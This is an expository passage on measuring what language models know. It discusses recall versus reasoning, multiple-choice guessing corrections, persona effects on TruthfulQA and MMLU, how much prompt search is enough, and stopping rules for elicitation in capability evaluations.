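An answer reached by reasoning may not have been stored in the model as a fact. Nobody can derive Einstein's birth year from general principles, so a model that gives it after reasoning has almost certainly recalled it. But a model can compute the product of two large numbers without ever having seen it. Many questions that are hard for experts fall in between. A chemist may remember what a reaction produces or work it out from the mechanism, and so may a model.

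Calderon and colleagues try to separate recall from inference by testing for stored facts without letting the model reason. If a model cannot complete the source passage but answers correctly after reasoning, they class the result as inference without encoding. The model may have combined other facts or made an educated guess, but the test may also have missed a fact the model had stored. Such cases were uncommon in their Wikipedia data but are probably more common in subjects where one fact follows from others.

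The filler experiment is further evidence that reasoning can work by recall. "Let me think." contains no premises, so the model did not derive its extra correct answers from it. The model could still have combined several facts internally, but for questions that ask for a single name or date, recall is the simpler explanation.

For questions about isolated facts, an evaluator can treat reasoning as a form of elicitation and count a correct answer as known. On a test such as GPQA, a score with reasoning is a lower bound on what the model can answer, whether by recalling the answer or working it out. Testing the same questions without reasoning does not isolate what the model has stored, because it may answer wrongly when it fails to recall something it has stored.

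### Recall and recognition

Free-form answers matched against a reference answer are the best basis for a lower bound on recall. Each question should have one specific correct answer and many possible wrong ones, so that guesses rarely succeed, and the model should be allowed to reason before answering. A base model may also need demonstrations. Matching can go wrong if a model lists several candidates or answers vaguely, so the grader should accept only a single definite answer.

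Multiple choice is better suited to testing recognition, which can succeed where recall fails. A model may state that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but be unable to name the band that played its first gig there. Calderon and colleagues found that models recalled facts less well when questions were reversed in this way, but recognised the answers among four options just as well as for direct questions.

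To measure recognition, the evaluator should balance the positions of the right answer and allow for clues in the options. Subtracting 1/m is not enough when the options alone give away answers. A stricter version of the formula replaces 1/m with b, the accuracy of a model that sees only the options:

k = (a − b) / (1 − b)

Suppose a model scores 70% on MMLU-Pro. The usual correction for guessing among ten options lowers this to 67%. Chandak and colleagues trained a model that reached 41% without seeing the questions, and using that as the baseline instead lowers the score to 49%. This second correction may be too strict, because the tested model may not use all the clues that a specially trained one can find. It may also be too lenient, because the 41% baseline does not account for options that a model can eliminate only after reading the question.

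Scoring the option text and reading probabilities directly are useful mainly for base models and for choices between two closely matched sentences. Neither method lets the model reason before answering, and a low score from either is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

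## Personas and the framing of the speaker

A prompt can also change a score by implying a particular speaker. How a base model continues a text depends on who seems to be writing. Many writers hold popular false beliefs, so a model can repeat an error under one prompt and give the right answer under another. Chat models answer as an assistant by default, but evaluators often tell them to answer as an expert instead.

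### How the implied speaker changes an answer

A simple model of this effect treats an answer's probability as an average over possible speakers:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(speaker | prompt) × P(answer | speaker)

Suppose a model is asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Well-informed writers say 95% of the time that nothing much happens and 5% of the time that you may get arthritis. For other writers, the figures are 15% and 80%. If the prompt makes a well-informed writer 30% likely, the model gives the true answer a probability of 39% and arthritis 57.5%, so it gets the question wrong. If a different prompt makes a well-informed writer 60% likely, the probabilities become 63% and 35%, and the same model gets the question right.

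The choice of speaker matters only for questions on which speakers disagree. Nearly everyone who names the capital of France says Paris, but in health, nutrition and law, lay opinion often differs from expert consensus. Some questions that require expertise are less affected, because hardly anyone except specialists writes about them and there is no popular wrong answer.

### 817 questions about popular errors

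*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models for "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that are likely in a model's training text. One example is GPT-3's claim that cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis, which people often say. GPT-3's wrong answer to 1,241 × 123 is a different kind of error, because the model had not learned to multiply.

TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely. They cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, and each has a source and a set of true and false reference answers. To produce the first 437, the researchers put a larger set of questions to the largest GPT-3 model, sampled several answers to each, and dropped the questions it consistently got right. They used this experience to write the other 380, which they did not test on the model.

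An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that always replied "I have no comment" would therefore score 100% for truthfulness, so human graders also marked whether each answer was informative. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question gave true answers to 94% of a sample of 250 questions, and answers that were both true and informative to 87%.

Larger models did worse than smaller ones, contrary to the usual pattern. The table shows the results for GPT-3.

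| GPT-3 size (parameters) | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

This inverse trend arises partly because small models often give true but uninformative answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The share of answers that were both true and informative did not fall with size overall. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which doesn't allow evasive answers, so they probably were more prone to popular errors.

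Lin and colleagues also checked whether odd phrasing caused the errors. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. GPT-3 placed the origin of fortune cookies in China, a common mistake, but correctly placed the origin of chocolate chip cookies in the United States. Larger models did better on these control questions. Paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores, which also suggests that the errors came from the questions' content.

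### The default, helpful and harmful prompts

The default prompt consists of six trivia questions with answers, three of which are also in Lacker's prompt for GPT-3. The answer to a question about the square root of banana is "I have no comment". Lin and colleagues still call their test zero-shot because none of these examples comes from TruthfulQA.

The helpful prompt introduces a Professor Smith, who is told to take each question literally, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The prompt then gives trivia examples. The harmful prompt contains three answers by a conspiracy theorist, one of which recommends crystals and energy healing. Lin and colleagues also tried a chat between two users, a blog post and no prompt. All results below are for the largest GPT-3 model.

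| Prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| None | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
| Blog post | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% |
| Chat | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% |
| Helpful | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Harmful | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

The helpful prompt gave the best truthfulness score in the study, 58%, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. Compared with the default prompt, it raised truthfulness by 38 points but the share of true and informative answers by only 3. Most of the gain came from answers that said nothing false but didn't answer the question. A prompt can thus raise a score without bringing out more knowledge, and it would be badly wrong to treat 58% as a lower bound on what GPT-3 knew.

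Under the default prompt, about 19% of GPT-3's informative answers were true. If the helpful prompt had removed informative answers at random, only about 12% of all answers would have been both true and informative. The actual figure was 21%, so the removal was not random. GPT-3 may have had some ability to identify the questions it was likely to get wrong. The prompt may also have corrected some answers while suppressing other correct ones, and the totals are not enough to separate these effects.

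The harmful prompt is better evidence that a speaker can hide a model's knowledge. It lowered the share of true and informative answers from 18.2% to 10.9%, so GPT-3 answered at least about 60 questions well after a prompt of ordinary trivia but not after one containing a conspiracy theorist's replies.

The comparison was also biased against the default prompt, because Lin and colleagues had used that prompt when they dropped the questions GPT-3 got right. On a graded scale of truthfulness, leaving out the prompt raised the average score from 20.9% to 27.5% on all questions, but only from 28.4% to 31.5% on the 380 unfiltered questions. Roughly half of the apparent gain may therefore come from how they chose the questions.

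### TruthfulQA since 2021

In a later appendix, Lin and colleagues reported that newer models had begun to improve with size. On a straight-line projection, OpenAI's InstructGPT would score only 48% on the multiple-choice version even with 10²⁰ parameters, though they expected faster progress. By January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level on a new two-option version, according to the announcement *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*. Recent base models also seemed to improve with size.

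The new version responded to a flaw in the old multiple-choice questions. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% without seeing the question. Several of the wrong options often paraphrased each other, so a model could do well by picking the odd one out. The announcement argues that models had probably not exploited this much, since nearly all scored higher with two options than with five or six. This is weak evidence, because guessing gives 50% with two options and at most 20% with five or more.

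The two-option version has a similar flaw. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negative words. Without access to the questions, it identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy on the 790 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Negative words mattered most, since the right reply to a question about a misconception is often a denial. The small model that Chandak and colleagues trained on answer options alone reached 83% on the same version.

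Namjoo and colleagues released a subset of 476 pairs on which their classifier scores only 52.2%. TruthfulQA remains the standard test of its kind, but its questions have been public since 2021, so models may have seen them in training. *HalluLens* (2025) also notes that some reference answers are wrong or out of date. A high score today is therefore weak evidence that a model knows better than popular opinion.

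### Truthful and untruthful personas

A base model learns from true and false text without labels to tell them apart. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests how it might still separate them. Sources that are usually right, such as Wikipedia or the BBC, tend to share other features, including a formal style and agreement on many facts. A model could group these sources into a truthful persona and less reliable ones into an untruthful persona. It would then infer from the prompt which persona is speaking and answer as that persona would.

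Joshi and colleagues first looked for such an inference in Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. They trained a classifier to predict whether Alpaca would answer a TruthfulQA question truthfully, using its activations while it processed the question. The classifier reached an F1 score of about 65%, and it did best once Alpaca had processed the whole question. This fits the hypothesis, but the classifier may have just detected questions that invite mistakes. Joshi and colleagues think the signal probably reflects the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

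They then trained Alpaca on answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. The table gives the share of truthful answers on those remaining questions and on a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions.

| Extra training | TruthfulQA, automatic grader | TruthfulQA, human graders | Separate questions, human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
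| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |

Learning that blood type has no influence on personality cannot teach a model about climate, so the training must have changed something more general. A fifth of the TruthfulQA data worked about as well as the full training set, as one would expect if Alpaca already had a truthful persona and training only switched the model to it.

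A less interesting explanation is that Alpaca learned to deny things. Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On the separate questions, training on true answers added only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 10. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on nine models' internal representations of TruthfulQA answers, then tested them on pairs in which the false answer contained the denials and hedging typical of true ones. Five of the nine scored below 50%. Training on TruthfulQA therefore often teaches the style of its true answers.

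The cleanest support for the hypothesis comes from a small model that Joshi and colleagues trained from scratch on equations by invented agents. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction, and each agent had its own probability of using the true one. When some agents were truthful on every operator and others on none, the model extended an agent's habits to an operator that agent had not used in the training data. When no group of agents was truthful throughout, the model showed no clear pattern.

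The model also seemed to compute both answers before giving one. For an agent that usually gave false answers, a classifier could read the true answer from the model's activations 92.7% of the time and the false answer 96.4% of the time. Control classifiers, trained to find the answer to an unrelated operation, reached only 47.8% and 24.6%. So a network can represent the true answer while giving the false one the speaker would give. Whether large language models do the same is less certain, because in this experiment a single token identified the agent and both answers were equally easy to compute.

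### Telling a model that it is an expert

If models have a truthful persona, telling a model that it is an expert might bring out more of its knowledge. In multiple-choice tests of chat models, this has not reliably helped. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) gave nine open models 2,410 MMLU questions under 162 roles, of which 112 were occupations and the rest were mostly social roles such as "mother". None of the roles significantly improved results over using no role, and some made them worse. Models scored about 0.4 points higher when the role matched the subject, such as a lawyer for a law question, than with other roles.

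Accuracy rose considerably when Zheng and colleagues chose the best role for each question after seeing the results, but this gave the model 162 chances to guess each answer. When they tried to predict the best role in advance, most methods barely beat a random choice, and for Qwen2.5 72B they did worse than random. Most of the apparent gain from choosing the best role therefore probably came from lucky guesses.

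*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found clearer harm. Accuracy on its main MMLU test was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with the longest. The table compares five models' scores without a persona, with an expert persona matched to the subject, and averaged across all 12 personas in the study, which included a critic and a safety monitor.

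| Model | No persona | Matched expert | Average of 12 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen 7B (reasoning) | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

Some of the larger losses may be formatting failures. On the social science questions, Llama 3.1's score fell from 77.3% to 21.8% with the expert persona. This is below chance, so the persona may have led the model to write replies that the scoring method could not parse.

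Hu and colleagues report the opposite pattern for the two reasoning models, but only on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that another model grades from 1 to 10. Personas of every kind tended to raise these models' scores on reasoning, coding and science. They attribute this to the longer prompt, which may trigger the style of reasoning the models learned in training. But with matched expert personas, the average score across all categories rose only from 6.51 to 6.73 for one model and fell slightly for the other. Both models lost accuracy on MMLU.

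Choosing the expert more carefully does not seem to help either. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o mini on 1,140 open questions in areas such as medicine, law and technology. For each question, a search program shortlisted the closest of 38 expert roles and a second model picked one. Another model graded the answers on a five-point scale. Compared with no role, the chosen experts raised the grade for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92, but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55 and accuracy from 4.05 to 4.01. The answers seemed more expert but were no more accurate, so grading that rewards depth could make the model appear to know more than it did without a role.

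### Base models and chat models

The implied speaker should matter more for base models than for chat models. A base model has only the prompt to indicate who is speaking. Training has already given a chat model a default speaker, usually an assistant that tries to be accurate, so telling a chat model that it is an expert may add little.

The best evidence for this comes from an early Anthropic model that Lin and colleagues discuss in their appendix. Anthropic had trained it to behave as if a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present. With this training, its multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA rose with size among the largest versions, whereas without it larger versions did worse, as with GPT-3. The training only built in the effect of a prompt, so it is unlikely to have supplied the missing facts. According to the 2025 announcement, base models also score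 substantially lower on TruthfulQA than chat models with similar results on general tests such as MMLU and MATH. That gap may be partly due to other things chat models learned, including how to correct misconceptions.

Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the more strongly developers had trained a model to follow instructions, the more accuracy it tended to lose on MMLU when given a persona. With the matched expert persona, Mistral 7B lost 1.4 points and Llama 3.1 8B lost 22 points.

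Both findings can be true. Chat training gives a model a better default speaker, so a neutral prompt hides less of what the model knows. But the training also makes the model respond more strongly to explicit instructions, including instructions to adopt another persona. Neither Zheng et al. nor Hu et al. tested base models, so their results cannot show which effect is larger. The safest choice for an evaluator is to prompt a base model with a well-informed speaker and leave a chat model's default speaker unchanged.

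### Playing ignorant or getting distracted

A persona can lower accuracy because the model imitates someone who would not know the answer, or because the extra text interferes with answering. In both cases, the model may still know the answer. The evaluator should choose a better-informed speaker if the cause is imitation, and remove the persona if the cause is interference.

The errors can help tell the two apart. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 which conditions aspartame causes, the harmful prompt produced a list including cancer, diabetes and autism, as a conspiracy theorist might give. The helpful prompt produced the answer that aspartame is not known to cause any health problems. Hu and colleagues describe a question about rolling at least 3 with two dice. Mistral 7B solved it without a persona, but when given the persona of a mathematics expert, it counted nine outcomes below 3,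 when there is only one. We would not expect a mathematician to say that, so this error looks like distraction.

In the tests by Hu and colleagues, personas with little relevant expertise also did about as much damage as matched experts, and longer descriptions did more damage than short ones. This suggests that the problem was the added text more than the speaker's identity. However, none of the three studies of expert personas was designed to test a speaker who knows little. They show that expert personas can distract chat models, but not how convincingly those models would play ignorant.

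A direct test could compare a model's scores when the prompt includes an ignorant persona, an expert persona or neutral text of the same length. The test would include questions that laypeople often get wrong and controls like the one about chocolate chip cookies. If the added text merely distracted the model, all three additions should lower scores on both kinds of question. If only the ignorant persona lowered scores, and mainly on questions that laypeople get wrong, the model would be imitating a speaker who does not know the answer.

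## How much prompt search is enough

Wording, examples, answer format and speaker can each lower a model's score, so an evaluator who wants a tighter lower bound has to try many prompts and keep the best score. Each new prompt tends to raise the bound less than the one before. How many prompts to try depends on how much accuracy varies between them and on whether the search includes the kinds of prompt that suit the model.

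### From a hand-written prompt to the oracle

Jiang and colleagues ran an early search of this kind on BERT. They used 41 types of fact from LAMA, such as a person's religion or a company's headquarters, with up to 1,000 facts of each type. Each type came with one hand-written prompt, and they added more by mining and paraphrasing. To mine prompts, they found Wikipedia sentences containing both the subject and object of a known fact and turned the connecting words into a prompt, such as "x was born in y". To paraphrase a prompt, they translated it into German and back. Each method supplied up to 40 prompts per type of fact.

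They then used a separate training set, with about 950 facts per type, either to pick the most accurate prompt or to learn a weight for each prompt and combine them all:

score(y) = Σ wᵢ log P(y | x, prompt i)

Here x is the subject, y is a possible answer, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The prediction is the answer with the highest score. The table gives the best result for each method. The last two columns count each distinct answer once, however many facts share it. This matters for native-language facts, for example, because more than half of them have the answer "French".

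| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | BERT-base, answers counted equally | BERT-large, answers counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 22.0% | 22.0% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Hand-written prompt | 31.1% | 32.3% | 22.8% | 25.7% |
| Best single prompt | 34.1% | 39.4% | 22.8% | 28.1% |
| Weighted ensemble | 39.6% | 43.9% | 26.6% | 30.7% |
| Per-question oracle | 52.6% | 56.1% | 38.0% | 42.2% |

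For BERT-base, only the 34.1% is a prompted ceiling in the sense used here, because it comes from one fixed prompt per type of fact, chosen on other facts. The 39.6% is also a fair score on fresh questions, but it requires putting every fact to the model dozens of times. It is a ceiling for a wider class of procedures. The 52.6% is not a ceiling at all, since nobody could pick the right prompt for each fact without already knowing the answer. (It covers hand-written and mined prompts, whereas the 47.9% oracle score given earlier covers hand-written prompts and paraphrases.)

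Even the smaller gains may not all reflect knowledge. When every distinct answer counts equally, the best single prompt for BERT-base gains nothing, and the ensemble's gain shrinks from 8.5 points to 3.8. The search may have favoured prompts that steer BERT towards common answers, which improves its guesses. It may also have drawn out knowledge of facts that happened to have common answers.

Gains varied widely by type of fact. Replacing "x is affiliated with the y religion" with "x who converted to y" raised accuracy by 60 points, and changing "plays in y position" to "plays at y position" raised it by 23. The best source of prompts also depended on the model. Paraphrases did better than mined prompts on BERT-base (34.1% against 31.6%) but worse on BERT-large (35.9% against 39.4%). An evaluator who tried only paraphrases would have scored BERT-large 3.5 points too low.

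### The best of k prompts

Suppose the true accuracies of the prompts in a class are roughly normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A random prompt falls below an accuracy x with probability Φ((x − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability that the best of k random prompts falls below x is therefore

P(best < x) = Φ((x − μ)/σ)^k

Setting this to one half gives the median of the best accuracy. For 100 prompts, Φ must equal 0.5^(1/100), or 0.9931, so x is 2.46 standard deviations above the mean. The expected value is slightly higher, at 2.51, because the distribution of the best accuracy has a longer upper tail. The table gives expected values for a standard deviation of 3 points.

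| Prompts tried | Standard deviations above the mean | Points above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 11.6 |

Trying the first ten prompts raises the best score almost as much as trying the next 990. A standard deviation of 3 points may be too high for recent models, since Li and colleagues found one of about 2 points when they changed the order or choice of examples. At 2 points, the best of 100 prompts would score only 5 points above the average prompt.

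These gains are possible only if the evaluator knows each prompt's true accuracy. If accuracy is around 70% and the evaluator compares prompts on 100 questions, each measured score has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the top-scoring prompt will often be a lucky one instead of the best one. If these errors were independent, the expected true gain from 100 prompts would fall from 7.5 points to 4.1. With 1,000 questions, it would be 6.8. The real loss is smaller because the evaluator tests every prompt on the same questions, so the scores share some of the error.

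The estimate fails if the distribution is skewed. Suppose 99% of prompts score 60% and the other 1% score 80%. The mean is 60.2% and the standard deviation is 2 points, so the normal formula puts the best of 100 prompts at 65.2%. But a search of 100 prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one of the good ones, and its expected best score is 72.7%. The religion prompts show that such rare successes occur. The distribution can also be skewed the other way, with most prompts working about equally well and a few failing badly. The formula then predicts a higher best score than any prompt can reach.

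A bigger search does not help if the class of prompts leaves out the good ones. A thousand paraphrases that all demand an immediate answer will not show what a model can do when it can reason before answering. The formula cannot detect this problem because it uses only the scores of prompts in the class.

### Estimating the whole distribution cheaply

Testing 100 templates in full costs 100 times as much as an ordinary evaluation. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which estimates the scores of all the templates from a few percent of the answers. It borrows a model from educational testing, where examiners estimate the ability of students who have answered different questions. Here the templates take the place of the students. The probability that template i gets question j right is

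P(Yᵢⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

where θᵢ is the quality of the template and βⱼ the difficulty of the question. With βⱼ at 0, raising θᵢ from 0 to 0.5 increases the chance of success from 50% to 62%. On a much easier question, with βⱼ at −3, the same improvement increases it only from 95% to 97%.

The method has four steps:

1. The evaluator runs a small sample of template and question pairs, chosen so that each template and each question appears about equally often.
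2. A logistic regression estimates θ and β from these results. It can also use features of the templates, such as the presence of colons or a numerical summary of the text.
3. For each template, the evaluator adds the observed results to the predicted probabilities for the questions not run, and divides by the number of questions.
4. The estimated scores of all the templates together give the distribution, including its median and upper end.

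On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues could accurately estimate the distribution of scores across 100 templates with only as many evaluations as it takes to run two templates in full. On BIG-Bench Hard, 200 answers, about 1% of the total, were usually enough for a good estimate of the median. Estimating the extremes took more answers, which is a drawback for an evaluator who wants the highest score. To find the best template, the evaluator can use the estimates to drop weak templates in rounds and use the remaining evaluations on the strongest. This found better templates than an earlier method did with the same number of evaluations.

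Maia Polo and colleagues suggest treating the 95th percentile of scores across prompt templates as the score an expert prompt engineer could achieve. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, this percentile is 4.9 points above the mean. It is a more stable target than the maximum, which keeps rising as more templates are added.

PromptEval's model assumes that a better template is better on every question. Sadrieh found that much of the variability comes from particular phrasings suiting particular examples, which contradicts this assumption. The average score of a template may still be about right, because such effects partly cancel, but PromptEval is unsuitable for estimating a per-question oracle.

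Maia Polo and colleagues tested 100 prompt templates on 15 open models and found none that all the models preferred. For most models, the gap between the best and worst templates averaged about 10 points within a single MMLU subject but was much smaller over the whole test. Searching for a template for each subject could therefore raise scores more than searching for one template for the whole test. However, subjects average only about 250 questions, so some of the 10-point gap must be due to chance.

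An evaluator may also want to know how many prompts give a stable average. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, call an evaluation reliable if its estimates of the mean and variance are within a set margin of their values over all equivalent prompts. They suggest a margin of one point with 90% probability. To find the number of prompts required, they run one model on 100 versions of the prompt and check how quickly the estimates from smaller samples converge. The number required differed between models and between MMLU, GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA. In their tests, a small Llama model gave a safe upper estimate of the number needed for a much larger one, so the check need not take much compute.

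If accuracy across prompts has a standard deviation of 3 points, the usual formula for a sample mean gives a rough estimate of 25 prompts to bring the mean within one point of its true value nine times out of ten, since (1.645 × 3)² is 24.4. The maximum converges much more slowly as prompts are added. Even with 100 prompts each, two independent searches would typically find best prompts whose true accuracies differ by 1.4 points.

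### Propose, score and keep

Automatic methods differ from a random search because they use earlier results to write or choose later prompts. They all repeat the same loop: propose some prompts, score them on labelled questions, and keep the best. The main differences are in how they make proposals:

- APE, from 2022, has a language model write candidate instructions and keeps the one that scores best.
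- OPRO, from 2023, shows a language model the earlier instructions with their scores and asks for a better one.
- MIPROv2, from 2024, proposes both instructions and sets of solved examples. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to decide which combination to try next.
- GEPA, from 2025, has a language model reflect in words on how a prompt performed and revise it.

Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, describe a complete prompt search. They started with a hand-written prompt and tested it on training questions. They then gave GPT-4o mini the prompt and the questions answered incorrectly with it, and the model wrote revised versions. They used a separate validation set to choose which versions to keep, and ran this loop at most three times. They scored the best prompt on 200 test questions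 that they had not used in the search.

### Gains on knowledge and on other tasks

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) measured how much such searches add on seven tests, using six models that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini. The table shows results averaged over the six models. The first two columns show results for a fixed prompt without examples. The random search tried 16 sets of up to three solved examples, and MIPROv2 ran 13 trials. Both searches let the model reason.

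| Test | No reasoning requested | Step-by-step reasoning | Random search | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadQA (medical knowledge) | 85.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| MedBullets (medical licensing) | 65.0% | 69.1% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 52.7% | 57.6% | 57.3% | 57.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 65.3% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 71.0% |
| Medec (errors in clinical notes) | 58.2% | 60.5% | 60.8% | 61.7% |
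| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.9% | 87.9% | 88.8% | 88.7% |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculation) | 18.0% | 27.6% | 27.3% | 27.3% |

Asking for reasoning added 2.7 points on HeadQA, the test closest to pure recall, and 9.6 on medical calculation. Once the prompt asked for reasoning, neither search added much on any test. The average across all seven tests rose from 61.4% to 66.2% with reasoning, and then to 66.3% with the searches.

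Krazius and colleagues also found little benefit from searching over instructions. On a fact-checking test, GPT-4o mini scored 80.5% with the hand-written prompt and 79.5–81.5% with the optimised ones. Over six tests, the average was 74.5% before the search and 74.0–74.3% after it. Adding solved examples helped more on fact checking, where the best score was 86.5%. With 200 questions per test, part of that six-point gain over the hand-written prompt could be luck.

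Prompt search seems to help more when a task depends on following instructions. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output, Aali and colleagues raised Qwen3 4B's score from 65.4% to 75.3% with reasoning, 78.4% with GEPA and 78.8% with MIPROv2. Agent tasks leave even more room for improvement, because an evaluator can also give the model tools and a procedure for using them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cites research in which such techniques, together with better prompts, improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. These gains are not evidence about stored facts, since a model with a web browser can look up facts it hasn't stored.

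On knowledge questions, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports a modest prompt search for chat models that are already allowed to reason before answering. This evidence covers only a few models, none of them the strongest available now. Faghih and colleagues' 7.7-point gain from optimised prompts on TruthfulQA is an exception, perhaps because that test rewards cautious answers as well as knowledge.

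### Why no search can prove that it has finished

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved that finding the best prompt is NP-hard. Given a fixed transformer (the type of network behind current language models) and a set of questions with answers, the task is to decide whether any prompt up to a certain length brings the model's loss below a given level. The length limit is polynomial in the length of the answers, and a low loss means that the model gives the right answers high probability.

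An evaluator can quickly check a proposed prompt by running the model and measuring the loss, but finding a good prompt is much harder because the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. Yu and colleagues show how to turn any such puzzle into a transformer and a set of questions for which a good prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for finding prompts would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The result holds even for a single question, and also when the model must produce the exact answer by always choosing the most likely token.

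This result is about the worst case. Yu and colleagues built their transformers to encode puzzles, and a model trained on ordinary text may be much easier to search. A practical search may well find the best prompt, but the theorem shows that, unless P = NP, no fast general method is guaranteed to find it.

The theorem also covers prompts that no evaluator would accept. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that putting the correct answer in the prompt trivially gives 100% accuracy. The best prompt is therefore often one that leaks the answers. But if the class of prompts is a fixed list of 100 templates, the evaluator can run them all and know which did best on those questions.

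### Three stopping rules

The simplest rule is to plot the best held-out score against the number of prompts tried and stop when the curve flattens. If prompt scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, going from 100 prompts to 200 adds 0.7 points. At 70% accuracy, a score on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the curve will look flat at 100 prompts even though going to 1,000 would add 2.2 points. A flat curve shows that a little more of the same search is unlikely to raise the score much. Because the evaluator uses the held-out scores to decide when to stop, the final score has to come from different questions.

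A flat curve is also weak evidence against rare good prompts. If 1% of the class works much better than the rest, a random sample of 50 prompts will include none of the good ones 61% of the time. The evaluator can instead choose the number of prompts in advance. The chance that k random prompts include at least one from the best 5% of the class is 1 − 0.95^k, which passes 95% at 59 prompts. For the best 1%, it takes 299. These numbers hold however performance is distributed across prompts, though the evaluator still needs enough questions to recognise the good prompt.

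Another rule is to run independent searches and stop when they agree. The two searches by Aali and colleagues gave scores within two points of each other in 35 of the 42 combinations of model and test. They agreed least on GPQA, the hardest of the knowledge tests, where their scores differed by more than two points for four of the six models. The largest gap was on MMLU-Pro, where Llama 3.3 70B scored 68.5% after the random search and 56.5% after MIPROv2. The model also scored 68.5% with the plain reasoning prompt, so MIPROv2 had lowered its score, probably because it had only 35 questions for comparing prompts. Running MIPROv2 alone would have underestimated the model by 12 points.

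Disagreement between searches is a clear sign that at least one has failed, but they may agree only because they share a limitation. Aali and colleagues capped all outputs at under 200 tokens, which leaves little room to work through a graduate science problem. The cap may have lowered every GPQA score, even though the curve was flat and the searches mostly agreed. They also ran each search only once, so we can't tell how much a method's results vary between runs.

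A third rule is therefore to try prompts of clearly different kinds before stopping. Aali and colleagues compared prompts on MedCalc-Bench with the same instructions and examples, with and without reasoning. Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% without reasoning and 21.7% with it, while GPT-4o averaged 19.9% and 26.8%. Among the prompts with reasoning, the standard deviation was only 1 point for Qwen3 4B and 0.2 points for GPT-4o. Rewording the prompts without reasoning was unlikely to close gaps of this size.

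Evaluators should therefore try many kinds of prompt before searching within any one kind. A few prompts of each kind (with and without examples, with short and long reasoning, in different answer formats and from different speakers) will usually reveal more than hundreds of paraphrases. The evaluator can then draw about 60 prompts from the most promising kind and run a second search from a different starting point. Nobody has a complete list of the kinds of prompt, so there is no clear point at which to stop adding them, but the evaluator can at least report which ones the search included.

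### How the UK institute does it

AISI tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, where an underestimate could lead to harm. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises its checklist. Researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study and keep test material out of the prompt search. They look for and fix egregious failures, try every prompt technique that might help, and report both positive and negative results.

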